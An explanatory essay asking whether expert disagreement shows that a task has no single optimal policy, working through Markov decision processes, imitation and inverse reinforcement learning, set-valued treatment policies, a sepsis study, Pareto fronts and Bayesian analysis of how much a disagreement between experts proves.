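# Does expert disagreement show that there is no single optimal policy?

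## What would it mean for a task to have a single optimal policy?

In decision theory, a policy is a rule for what to do, or with what probability, in each situation. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher on a given numerical measure of what counts as good. Experts at a task often seem to follow different policies. Surgeons choose different operations for the same complaint, drivers keep different gaps to the car in front, and chess grandmasters prefer different moves. These differences could mean that such tasks have no single best policy, but they could also have other explanations. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who trains a machine on recordings of experts, because most methods for doing so assume that the expert acts optimally, or close to it.

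In the 1990s the health researcher Iain Chalmers broke his ankle on holiday in the United States. An orthopaedic surgeon there put the leg in a temporary splint and said it would need six weeks in a plaster cast once the swelling went down. A couple of days later, an orthopaedic surgeon at a fracture clinic in Britain dismissed this plan without hesitation and called plaster wholly inappropriate. Chalmers asked whether he could join a controlled comparison of the two treatments. According to Testing Treatments' *When practitioners disagree*, the surgeon answered that trials are for people who are unsure whether they are right, and that he was sure.

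Suppose an engineer wants a machine to learn from both surgeons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, trained policies for a surgical robot on two tasks, picking up a needle and cutting during gallbladder removal, and drew part of the training data from open-source surgical videos. The added videos substantially improved how well the policies coped with real tissue. But such videos presumably show the habits of many surgeons, and a learner that copies them treats whatever each surgeon did as an example to follow. If two of them disagree the way Chalmers's surgeons did, the learner gets opposite answers to the same question without the reasons behind them.

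### Policies, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines it with five parts: a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for where action $a$ leads from state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ that scores taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, normally just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything that is relevant to the outcome. For the ankle, the state would cover the type of fracture, the swelling and the patient's age; the actions would be cast, brace or nothing; and the reward would combine things like pain, stiffness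 and the ability to climb stairs.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Its value function is the total discounted reward that somebody following it can expect from a given starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^{2}\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \;\big|\; s_0=s \,\big]$$

The related function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total when the first action is $a$, whatever the policy would have chosen, and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. The best achievable values are

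$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(s), \qquad Q^{*}(s,a)=\max_{\pi}Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

and an optimal policy is one that reaches $V^*(s)$ in every state at once.

At least one such policy always exists in this model, and at least one is deterministic, meaning that it picks a single action in each state. Chi and colleagues call it "the optimal policy", which is common usage, but the theorem only establishes "at least one". *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) states that there may be several and that they all share the same $V^*$ and $Q^*$. The best value is therefore unique even when several policies achieve it. A task has a single optimal policy exactly when, in every state, one action has a higher $Q^*$ than all the others.

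All of this depends on $r$. "Treat this ankle" is not yet a task in the required sense, because it doesn't specify how to weigh an extra week of pain against a weaker calf. Until someone specifies that, there is no answer to whether it has a single optimal policy.

Real experts are never exactly optimal, so a looser standard is also useful. A policy is nearly optimal, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if $V^{\pi}(s) \ge V^{*}(s)-\varepsilon$ in every state. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 is then one per cent of that maximum, which may or may not be a small loss, depending on the task.

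### Learning from demonstrators

Imitation learning means training a machine to act from recordings of demonstrators, who may be people or programs. Showing a robot what to do is often easier than writing down a reward function, and safer than letting it experiment. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), the approach assumes that the expert supplies "optimal, or at least good, behavior", which stands in for the missing reward. The textbook also warns that imitation may disappoint if the expert is "suboptimal or inconsistent". But an inconsistent dataset need not contain suboptimal behavior, since two surgeons could act differently and both be right. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) adds that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert. According to *Going Beyond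 Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most of the literature assumes optimality only implicitly, and methods that rely on this assumption reproduce the expert's mistakes.

Behaviour cloning is the most direct version. It treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: given recorded pairs of situation and action $(s_i,a_i)$, adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ until it predicts the actions well, for instance by minimising

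$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This formula does not depend on whether $a_i$ was a good choice. The recorded action serves as a label, as "cat" does for a photograph of a cat. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, note that most imitation algorithms assume every demonstration comes from the optimal policy. In their model, a fraction $\alpha_i$ of demonstrator $i$'s data comes from an optimal policy and the rest from a suboptimal one. The model therefore doesn't assume that all the demonstrators are good, but it does assume that they share the same optimal policy and the same suboptimal one, and differ only in $\alpha_i$. If one surgeon always uses plaster and the other never does, this model has to treat the difference as one of expertise.

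Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from behaviour to the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, from 2000, describes the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", so here the assumption sits in the definition. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had driving in mind, where it is hard to write down how speed, comfort and safety should trade off. They think of the expert as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = w^{\top}\phi(s,a)$. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the discounted total of each feature that a policy can expect to collect. The expert's optimality then becomes an inequality that the weights $w$ must satisfy:

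$$w^{\top}\mu(\pi_{\text{expert}}) \;\ge\; w^{\top}\mu(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Many different weights can pass this test, including the useless choice $w=0$, so practical methods need another rule to choose among them. If two experts act differently and the same $w$ has to satisfy the inequality for both, each expert must score at least as well as the other, so their scores must be equal. The conclusion that both policies are optimal would then only repeat the assumption built into the method.

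Later work relaxes the assumption but does not abandon it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) allows for several demonstrators of different quality, such as racing drivers from amateurs to professionals, but still includes an optimal one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a "soft-optimal" expert, who favours better actions but does not always take the best one, and then extends its results to an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective. Both papers still assume a single target reward, from which the imperfect experts depart.

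### The argument in premises

The inference from expert disagreement to many good policies goes like this:

1. Experts act nearly optimally.
2. Experts act differently in the same situation.
3. So more than one policy is nearly optimal.

The claim that the experts are nearly optimal supports the argument only if they are nearly optimal under the *same* reward function and in the situation where they differ. Surgeons earn their reputations from results across all their patients, which corresponds to an average of $V^{\pi}(s)$ over the states they usually meet. A surgeon can have an excellent average and still be wrong about one type of fracture, so what people generally know about experts doesn't show that they are nearly optimal in the particular case where they disagree.

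"The same situation" also has to be defined strictly, as the same state, the same available actions and the same chances of each outcome. The medical publication NEJM Clinician asks a vascular surgeon and an interventional neuroradiologist whether to treat a 75-year-old woman's narrowed carotid artery with surgery or a stent. The case description specifies that the hospital has teams experienced in both procedures. Without that detail, the two specialists could recommend different treatments just because different treatments were available where they worked.

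If all of this holds, the conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it sounds. For any tolerance above zero there are endless nearly optimal policies, because an optimal policy can be changed to do something else very rarely, say one time in a million. The conclusion is interesting only when the policies differ substantially, such as in whether they use plaster. It also doesn't show that there is no single optimal policy, because two policies can both be within $\varepsilon$ of the best while one is strictly better than the other. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, nobody may care about the difference, but that is a judgement about stakes that can't be drawn from the disagreement alone.

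### Four explanations of expert variation

"Expert variation" here means any difference in what experts do or recommend in situations that look the same, whatever the cause. It has four broad explanations, and the example of Chalmers's ankle can illustrate all of them.

The argument explains expert disagreement by multiple optima, meaning that two or more policies are equally good by the same reward function. *Use of cast immobilisation versus removable brace in adults* (Kearney, McKeown and colleagues, 2021) reports something close to this. The trial randomly assigned 669 British patients with ankle fractures to a plaster cast or a removable brace. After 16 weeks the groups differed by 1.8 points on a 100-point ankle score, in favour of the brace, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 5.6. The smallest difference that clinicians count as important is 10 points. A two-year follow-up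 in Bone & Joint also found the brace as effective as plaster. Many clinicians had been confident anyway, and did not invite 579 eligible patients to join the trial because they preferred a specific treatment. The trial does not settle Chalmers's own case, because it left out patients whose clinicians thought they needed neither cast nor brace, and because a near-tie on average can hide real differences between individual patients.

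Differing values would mean that the surgeons were maximising different reward functions. Testing Treatments suggests that the American may have cared more about relieving pain, and the British surgeon more about the muscle wasting that comes with immobilisation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that plaster scores 8 out of 10 for pain relief and 4 for preserving muscle, while no plaster scores 5 and 8. A surgeon who puts 70% of the weight on pain gets 6.8 for plaster and 5.9 without it. One who puts 30% on pain gets 5.2 and 7.1. Each surgeon has exactly one best action and has picked it. The two options tie only if the weight on pain is 4/7. The patient is the obvious candidate for whose weights should count, and Testing Treatments asks why neither surgeon consulted him.

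Differing errors could also explain the surgeons' disagreement. They may have wanted the same thing for the same patient, but at least one of them misjudged how to get it. One may have overestimated how fast muscle wastes in a cast, or missed a study the other had read. Both may also have been wrong, in different directions.

Finally, the experts may have faced different situations, because they differed in information, abilities or circumstances. The surgeons saw the ankle a couple of days apart, and swelling changes in that time. The American was treating a traveller who would soon be out of reach, whereas the British clinic could call him back. In the model, such differences change the state, the available actions or the transition probabilities, so each surgeon may have had a different problem with its own solution. The same issue arises when a robot learns from a human. Gammelli and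 colleagues point out that a policy optimal for the expert may not be optimal for a learner with different capabilities.

These explanations are not perfectly distinct. A surgeon who has not read a relevant study lacks information, but keeping up with research is part of the job, so it makes more sense to count this as an error and reserve "differing information" for facts about the case that one expert could see and the other could not. More than one explanation can also apply to the same disagreement. Of the four, only multiple optima would support the conclusion that there is no single optimal policy. How strongly disagreement is evidence for one of the others is a separate question.

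### One best policy that nobody knows

"There is no single optimal policy" is easy to confuse with "there is one, but nobody knows it". Suppose that plaster leaves patients like Chalmers 15 points better off on the ankle score, but no one has run the study that would show this. Then the task has a best action, and the surgeons disagree because medical knowledge is incomplete. Both could be behaving reasonably even though one recommends the worse treatment.

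Slides on patient care under uncertainty from the econometrics centre cemmap (2024) divide this kind of choice into two steps. The first is to discard any dominated option, which roughly means one for which some alternative does at least as well however the unknown facts turn out, and better in some cases. The second is to choose among the remaining options, and according to the slides there is no optimal way to do this, only various reasonable ones. That claim is about choosing *without knowing* the transition probabilities $P$, so it does not support the view that the task has many best policies. Once $P$ is known, there may be a single best policy. A surgeon could also assign probabilities to the unknown facts and maximise the expected result. The resulting choice is optimal relative to those probabilities, and a colleague who assigns different ones may get a different answer.

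When Kearney and colleagues began their trial, nobody knew whether the cast or the brace was better. The two turned out to be nearly equal. If there had been a 15-point gap instead, surgeons' recommendations before the trial would have been the same, so a machine trained on those recommendations could not have learned from them whether the treatments differed.

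## How can several different policies be equally good?

The cast and the brace came out nearly equal when Kearney and colleagues compared them. In a Markov decision process, two policies can also tie exactly. If the process has a finite number of states and actions, its optimal values $V^*$ are the only solution of what is known as the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\,\Big]$$

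The expression in brackets is $Q^*(s,a)$. The equation determines how high the maximum is, but more than one action may reach it. Any policy that sticks to such actions is optimal, including one that picks among them by tossing a coin. (In games against an opponent who adapts, the coin can even be necessary.)

In a 2×2 grid, a robot starts at the top left and earns a reward of 1 for entering the bottom right square, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It can go right and then down, or down and then right. Either way, its first move takes it to a square one move from the goal, which has a value of 1, so both first moves have $Q^* = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Two demonstrators could take different routes every time, and no amount of data would show that either route was better. An empty 8×8 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners has 3,432 shortest routes, all equally good.

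Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) note in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that multiple optimal policies for one objective usually differ in the actions they take or the states they visit. The researchers were instead looking for neural networks that act identically but rely on different features of the situation. The human equivalent would be two surgeons who always choose the same operation for different reasons. They don't count as an example of expert variation, because they always act the same way.

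A tiny change can break an exact tie. If a square on one of the tied routes through a grid carries a bonus of 0.001, only the route through that square is optimal. Treatments and roads are less symmetrical than grids, so exact ties between two treatments or two roads are probably rare. But a difference of 0.001 may not matter to anyone, which is why most research on equally good policies is about near-ties.

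### Policies that return a set of actions

*Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2011) is motivated by software that advises doctors. A program that recommends only one treatment at each step leaves the doctor no room for judgement, even when the second-best treatment is almost as good. The paper instead proposes a policy that assigns each state a set of acceptable actions, without probabilities, and lets the user choose. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) calls this a set-valued policy.

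To evaluate such a policy, one has to assume something about what the user will choose. Both papers assume the worst, namely that the user always picks the worst action in the set, now and at every later step. The values of a set-valued policy $\pi$ are then

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{a\in\pi(s)}Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid s,a}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

and the policy counts as near-optimal, within a margin $\zeta$, if

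$$V^{\pi}(s)\;\ge\;(1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

With $\zeta = 0.05$, the user can choose freely from the sets at every step and still expect at least 95% of the best achievable total.

The margin here is a percentage, not a fixed amount. Tang and colleagues argue that a loss that is acceptable for a fairly healthy patient could be devastating for a very sick one. A drop of five percentage points lowers one patient's chance of survival from 90% to 85%, but it halves the chance of a patient who started at 10%. But a percentage margin depends on where zero is on the scale, and it stops making sense when values are negative.

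### Small losses accumulate

The obvious way to build a set-valued policy, which is to include every action with $Q^*(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)V^*(s)$, fails because $Q^*$ is the value of taking an action once and acting optimally from then on. The user may well take slightly worse actions at later steps too, which $Q^*$ does not account for.

Suppose a treatment has five steps, and a doctor who takes the best action at each step achieves a value of 1. Each step also offers a slightly worse action, which keeps 95% of the value the remaining steps would produce. Each of these five worse actions has a $Q^*$ value of 0.95, so $\zeta = 0.05$ allows all of them. A doctor who takes all five achieves $0.95^5$, or about 77% of the best value, instead of the intended 95%.

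Loops can make the result even worse. In the four-square example with $\zeta = 0.2$, stepping back to the start from a square next to the goal has a $Q^*$ of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the set includes that step. But a robot that steps back every time never reaches the goal, so its total reward is zero.

Tang and colleagues avoid this by testing each action with $Q^{\pi}$, which accounts for the worst choices that the policy allows later. One can work backwards through the five-step treatment. At the last step, the worse action lowers the value to 0.95, which is just acceptable. A second worse action at any earlier step would lower it to $0.95^2$, or about 0.90, so the doctor gets a choice only at the last step.

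One could equally well allow the choice only at the first step. There are five such policies, one for each step, and each is acceptable, but combining any two breaks the limit. Milani Fard and Pineau give a similar example, in which two sets of choices are each near-optimal but their union is not. Whether an action is near-optimal therefore depends on what happens at the other steps, as well as on the action and the situation. Likewise, if five surgeons each depart from the best procedure at a different step, each keeps 95% of the value, but a learner that copies all five departures keeps only 77%.

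Tang and colleagues tested the idea on FrozenLake, a standard problem in which a character crosses a grid without falling into the water. Several routes to the goal take the same number of steps, and the researchers added tiny rewards to turn these ties into near-ties. At margins below 4%, the simple $Q^*$ method broke the limit and offered only slightly more choice than their own algorithm, which stayed within it. Their proof that the algorithm works covers only problems without loops or negative rewards. On problems with loops, the algorithm sometimes failed to converge, especially when the margin was wide or future rewards were weighted heavily.

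### Do near-ties in a model reflect near-ties in the world?

Milani Fard and Pineau applied their method to a trial of depression treatments with over 4,000 patients, where the goal was remission. They classified patients by symptom severity, in four bands, and by which of up to four treatment steps they had reached. At the second step, cognitive therapy was the single best treatment for the mildest band. A margin of 1.5% added the antidepressant sertraline, and a margin of 2% brought the total to four options. Across all four bands, the number of recommended treatments rose from 4 with no margin to 11 with a margin of 2%.

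These numbers come from estimated remission rates. The data were limited for 19 treatments and 304 combinations of state and treatment, so random error could easily produce or hide a difference of 2%. Milani Fard and Pineau distinguish offering several actions because they are about equally good from offering them because the data aren't sufficient to identify the best one. They studied the first case and left the second to future work.

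They also tested whether such sets help people in a game where players click through Wikipedia to find pages containing a target word. A computer model of the game highlighted words from its near-optimal sets, with a margin of 10%. When the target was "marriage", the model playing alone found 1.88 pages on average, unaided people found 1.94, and people with the hints found 2.63. The hints helped significantly for three of the four targets reported. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game. Players who had to choose from a shortlist made by an AI did about 30% better than unaided players and over 2% better than the AI.

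If the models' values had been exactly right, nobody choosing from a shortlist could have done better than the model's first choice. So the values were wrong in some situations, and people could sometimes tell. This can happen when the person has information the program lacks, which Straitouri and colleagues explicitly allow for. Two treatments might be equally good for "a patient with moderate symptoms" even though one is much better for the particular patient being treated.

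### The sepsis experiment

The main experiment by Tang and colleagues was about treating sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Intensive care doctors have to decide how much fluid to give through a drip and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers used the records of 20,940 patients, of whom 2,883 died in hospital. They sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states and the treatments into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, with a new decision every four hours. The only rewards were +100 for survival and −100 for death.

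At $\zeta = 0.05$, half of the states had more than one near-optimal action. These were often neighbouring doses, which is plausible. More surprisingly, very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors came out as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that their outcomes are similar either way. The result could also be an artefact of the records. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest people, so if the 750 states don't fully capture how sick someone is, harm caused by the illness will look like harm caused by the treatment.

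Healthier states had more near-optimal actions on average than sicker ones. The researchers hypothesize that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. But at least part of this pattern could come from the percentage margin. On a scale from −100 to +100, and ignoring the discount factor, a patient with a 95% chance of survival has a value of 90. A margin of 5% is then 4.5 points, or 2.25 percentage points of survival. At a 60% chance of survival, the value is 20, and the same margin allows a loss of only half a percentage point. Below 50%, the value is negative, and the algorithm allows only the best action. Sicker patients would therefore get fewer options even if treatment mattered equally for everyone.

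The bigger problem is that nobody tried these policies on patients. The researchers relied on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would perform from the records of doctors who were following a different one. They calculated the following values, using two different estimators:

| Policy | First estimator | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated optimal policy | 91.6 | 92.2 |
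| Set-valued policy, $\zeta = 0.05$ | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The patients' actual outcomes under their doctors averaged 73.1. Taken literally, a value of 92 means that about 96% of patients would survive, compared with the 86% who did. Cutting deaths from 14% to 4% just by adjusting doses would be an astonishing advance, so the estimates are much more likely to be too high. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these methods and say they mainly aimed to find reasonable near-equivalent actions rather than the best sepsis treatment.

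This is still a problem six years later. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) also uses 25 dose combinations, and it relies on indirect measures, such as how often a policy agrees with the clinician, because policies cannot be tested on live patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma. A program that imitates clinicians ignores outcomes, while one that maximises estimated value drifts towards treatments whose value cannot be verified from the records. Without randomised trials, the finding that half the states have several good options describes a model of sepsis and may or may not hold for sepsis itself.

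### Equal, or just hard to tell apart?

Several algorithms trained on the same patient data can recommend different treatments for the same patient. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this disagreement to treatments whose outcomes are statistically indistinguishable. If two treatments are equally good, each algorithm still has to pick one, and the pick is more or less arbitrary. The algorithms are like experts with the same training and goals, so differences in training or goals can't explain why they disagree.

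One method uses confidence intervals. For each treatment, it estimates a lower and an upper bound on the patient's expected outcome. It finds the highest lower bound and keeps every treatment whose upper bound reaches it. If treatment A probably scores between 60 and 70, B between 55 and 65, and C between 40 and 50, the highest lower bound is 60, so the method keeps A and B and drops C.

The researchers tested this on simulated patients whose best treatments they knew. For half of the patients, treatments 1 and 2 were equally good and better than the other two options. For the rest, treatment 3 was best. A policy that returns one treatment cannot return both members of the tied pair. With bounds from a linear statistical model, which suited the simulation, the new method returned exactly the right pair for 81% of the first group and only treatment 3 for everyone in the second. With bounds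 from a more flexible model, it returned the exact answer for only 31% of the first group and 18% of the second, and it kept 2.64 of the four treatments on average. The best treatments were the same in both cases, so the longer lists reflected only wider bounds. A long list can therefore mean that the treatments are equally good or that the analyst is too uncertain to tell them apart.

The same ambiguity remains in real data. In records of 18,538 cycles of hormone treatment for in-vitro fertilisation, a second method kept several of the six possible doses as options for most patients, and a stricter setting tended to rule out the high doses first. In 32,480 accident records, the decision was whether to give a massive blood transfusion. The researchers' preferred version left that decision to the doctor for 15% of the test patients, and the estimated results of all the methods were close to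 what clinicians already achieved.

A simulation can show how close the best policies are in value without uncertainty obscuring the comparison. *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Yazzourh and Moodie, 2026) uses a simplified model of chemotherapy in which a doctor sets the dose once a month for six months, balancing tumour size against toxicity. Yazzourh and Moodie trained on 500 simulated patients and tested on 5,000. The near-equivalent policies produced almost the same average course of disease as the best one, and all of them beat every fixed dose. They conclude that the best policy is part of a plateau of similarly good policies rather than an isolated peak.

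This may overstate how flat the plateau is. The method applies the tolerance at only one stage and looks for the best action at every other stage, so that losses don't accumulate. This makes the policies similar by construction, which may partly explain why they behave alike. Still, we should expect a plateau whenever the dose is adjustable and the benefit rises and falls smoothly with it, because a small change in dose near the top of a smooth curve makes very little difference.

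### Several objectives

Tang and colleagues had another reason to expect near-ties in sepsis. Survival is easy to measure, but using it as the only reward makes some treatments look equivalent even though they differ in side effects or invasiveness. Accounting for these differences requires more than one objective. For example, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) uses 11,739 records of intensive care patients and derives a separate optimal policy for each of three rewards. The first reward is based on signs such as blood pressure and urine output, the second on the estimated risk of death, and the third on whether the patient left intensive care alive.

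In an invented example, surgery scores 0.80 for survival and 0.60 for how well the patient functions afterwards, while drugs score 0.78 and 0.75. Neither treatment is at least as good as the other on both objectives, so neither dominates. Radiotherapy, at 0.77 and 0.70, is worse than drugs on both, so there is no reason to choose it. The options that no other option dominates, here surgery and drugs, form the Pareto front.

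To choose between these two, one needs to know how much each objective matters. If survival gets a weight $w$ and function gets $1-w$, the totals are

$$\text{surgery: } 0.80w+0.60(1-w), \qquad \text{drugs: } 0.78w+0.75(1-w)$$

and they are equal at $w = 15/17$, or about 0.88.

| Weight on survival | Surgery | Drugs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.765 | Drugs |
| 0.80 | 0.760 | 0.774 | Drugs |
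| 0.88 | 0.776 | 0.776 | Tie |
| 0.95 | 0.790 | 0.779 | Surgery |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.780 | Surgery |

Two doctors who weight survival at 0.50 and 0.95 will disagree about treatment. Each has one best choice under their own weights, as in the ankle example. Both treatments are on the Pareto front, but they are not tied like the routes on the grid. The demonstrators could swap routes and lose nothing, whereas the doctors would each do worse by their own standard if they swapped treatments.

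The same numbers can also produce a near-tie. If survival is the only objective, drugs achieve 97.5% of what surgery does, so a set-valued policy with a 5% margin includes both. The patient can then choose drugs for the sake of function, accepting slightly lower survival. With equal weights, surgery reaches only 91.5% of the value of drugs, so the set excludes it. Whether a task has several nearly optimal policies therefore depends on which objectives the reward includes.

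Weighted sums also miss some reasonable choices. Suppose a less invasive operation scores 0.79 for survival and 0.65 for function. Nothing dominates it, but either surgery or drugs has a higher total under any weighted sum of the two scores, the kind of reward Abbeel and Ng used for driving. A doctor might still sensibly choose it, for example by requiring a function score of at least 0.65 and then maximising survival. Yazzourh and Moodie report that Lizotte and Laber (2016) applied Pareto dominance directly, together with patients' preferences, to data from CATIE, a trial of schizophrenia drugs.

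### When the best action depends on who is acting

Two experts can share a reward function, judge the situation correctly and still have different optimal policies, because one carries out the actions more skilfully. Imagine, again with invented numbers, a surgeon removing a tumour that lies next to a nerve. Cutting close to the nerve removes more of the tumour and is worth 10, but a slip damages the nerve and subtracts 50. Staying farther from the nerve is worth 6 and carries no risk. The close cut has an expected value of $10 - 0.05 \times 50 = 7.5$ for a surgeon who slips 5% of the time but only 5 for one who slips 10% of the time, so the first should cut close and the second should stay farther away. The best choice changes at a slip rate of 8%.

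The two surgeons have different transition probabilities, and so different $Q^*$ values. The wider cut is the best that the less steady surgeon can do alone, but it is not as good as the close cut made by the steadier surgeon, which every patient would prefer. If the less steady surgeon could easily refer the patient to the steadier one, referral would be the optimal action, and the two would no longer disagree about which cut the patient should have.

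The best policy for a machine that learns from the steadier surgeon also depends on the machine's own slip rate. If its arm slips 10% of the time, copying that surgeon's decisions perfectly earns 5, while the less skilled surgeon's more cautious policy would earn 6.

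## Does disagreement show that some experts are wrong?

In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued that agreement is a necessary condition of expertise. On this view, experts are like measuring instruments. If one thermometer in a room shows 18 degrees and another shows 25, at least one is faulty, because the room has only one temperature. By the same reasoning, if supposed experts make sharply conflicting forecasts, we should doubt whether they are experts.

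In *What does it mean when experts disagree?* (2001), James Shanteau, a psychologist known for studying expert judgement, replied that disagreement may come from the kinds of problems experts work on and the role they play, and needn't be a sign of incompetence. The chapter quotes the poet Charles Churchill, who wrote in 1764 that "by different methods different men excel." Shanteau notes that earlier writers thought disagreement necessary, although decision researchers often seem perplexed when experts disagree widely and consistently.

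Einhorn's condition would disqualify many people if it required close agreement. According to figures Shanteau collected, experts' judgements typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.55 in a variety of fields, and at 0.68 to 0.83 in finance. (A correlation of 1 means two experts' ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) One of Shanteau's students compared 11 accounting students, 10 senior auditors and 10 audit partners, and found average correlations of 0.66, 0.76 and 0.83. Agreement rose with experience, as Einhorn would expect. But people also absorb conventions over decades in a profession, so the auditors may have been converging on the truth, a custom, or both.

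How accurate can experts be if they correlate at only 0.40? Suppose that every case has one right answer, that two experts are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent. Then the correlation between them is the square of each one's correlation with the truth:

$$r_{\text{between experts}} = r_{\text{with truth}}^2$$

A correlation of 0.40 between experts therefore implies about 0.63 with the truth. They could do better if their errors tended to go in opposite directions, but only up to a limit:

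$$r_{\text{with truth}} \le \sqrt{\frac{1+r_{\text{between experts}}}{2}}$$

For 0.40 this limit is about 0.84. So Einhorn was partly right, because if there is one right answer, low agreement limits how accurate the experts can all be. But high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because experts who share a false theory can agree perfectly. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied panels of experts whose estimates could later be compared with the true values and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed.

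These correlations are also weak evidence of whether experts would make the same decisions. If one surgeon always rates a patient's need for an operation 20 points higher than a colleague does, their ratings correlate perfectly. But if both operate at 50 points or more, they will disagree about every patient the first surgeon rates from 50 to 69. The level of correlation may also depend on the task. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models correlation as a result of the decision situation and looks for conditions under which two judges would correlate perfectly or not at all. The auditors may have agreed more than experts in other fields partly because their problem was easier to agree on.

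### How much does one disagreement show?

Suppose that a doctor has to choose between two treatments, and compare two hypotheses. Under the first, one treatment is better, and each expert independently finds it 80% of the time. Two experts disagree when exactly one of them finds it, which has a probability of

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

Under the second hypothesis, the treatments are equally good and each expert picks at random, so two experts disagree 50% of the time. A disagreement is more likely if the treatments tie, but only by a factor of $0.50/0.32$, or about 1.6. By Bayes' rule, seeing a disagreement multiplies the prior odds of a tie by this factor. A prior probability of 50% therefore rises to 61%, and a prior of 10% rises to only 15%.

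The factor depends heavily on how good the experts are:

| Chance that each expert finds the better treatment | Chance that two experts disagree | Factor in favour of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 1.04 |
| 80% | 32% | 1.56 |
| 90% | 18% | 2.78 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 5.26 |

Disagreement between mediocre experts is almost no evidence of a tie, since they would disagree nearly half the time even if one policy were better. Disagreement between excellent experts is stronger evidence. The relevant accuracy is the expert's accuracy on cases like the one in dispute, not their overall average. Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* that judging the quality of someone's intuition requires knowing how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. Knowing both would help in deciding which row of the table applies.

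In theory, asking more experts helps a lot. If 20 independent experts split 10 to 10, this favours a tie over the 80% hypothesis by a factor of about 87. If they split 16 to 4, it favours a single better treatment over a tie by a factor of about 24, assuming that either treatment was equally likely to be the better one. But these results depend heavily on the 80% figure. If one treatment is better and nobody can tell which, we should still expect an even split, so the split is no evidence of a tie.

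The assumption that experts judge independently is also strong. Twenty surgeons from the same hospital may have learned their preference from the same professor, which would make their opinions closer to one independent opinion than to twenty. They could then all prefer the same treatment even if another were equally good.

### Asking the same expert twice

More can be learned by giving an expert the same case again. If each choice has an independent 80% chance of being right, the expert will choose the same treatment both times with a probability of

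$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

This covers being right twice and being wrong twice. Someone with a stable style would repeat the choice nearly every time. The table compares four simple explanations:

| Explanation | Two experts disagree | One expert repeats a choice |
|---|---|---|
| One better treatment, independent slips | 32% | 68% |
| Tie, with a fresh random pick each time | 50% | 50% |
| Tie, with experts split evenly between two stable styles | 50% | Nearly 100% |
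| One better treatment, with half the experts holding a stable false belief that the other is better | 50% | Nearly 100% |

Repeating the choice is a good way to rule out slips. An expert who slips independently 20% of the time would make the same choice on all of ten occasions only about 11% of the time. If one expert does this and a second makes the opposite choice all ten times, slips at that rate are no longer a serious explanation for both results.

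But style, a stable false belief and a stable difference in values would all produce the same figures, so we cannot tell them apart by adding more repetitions. We need other information, such as what happened to the patients.

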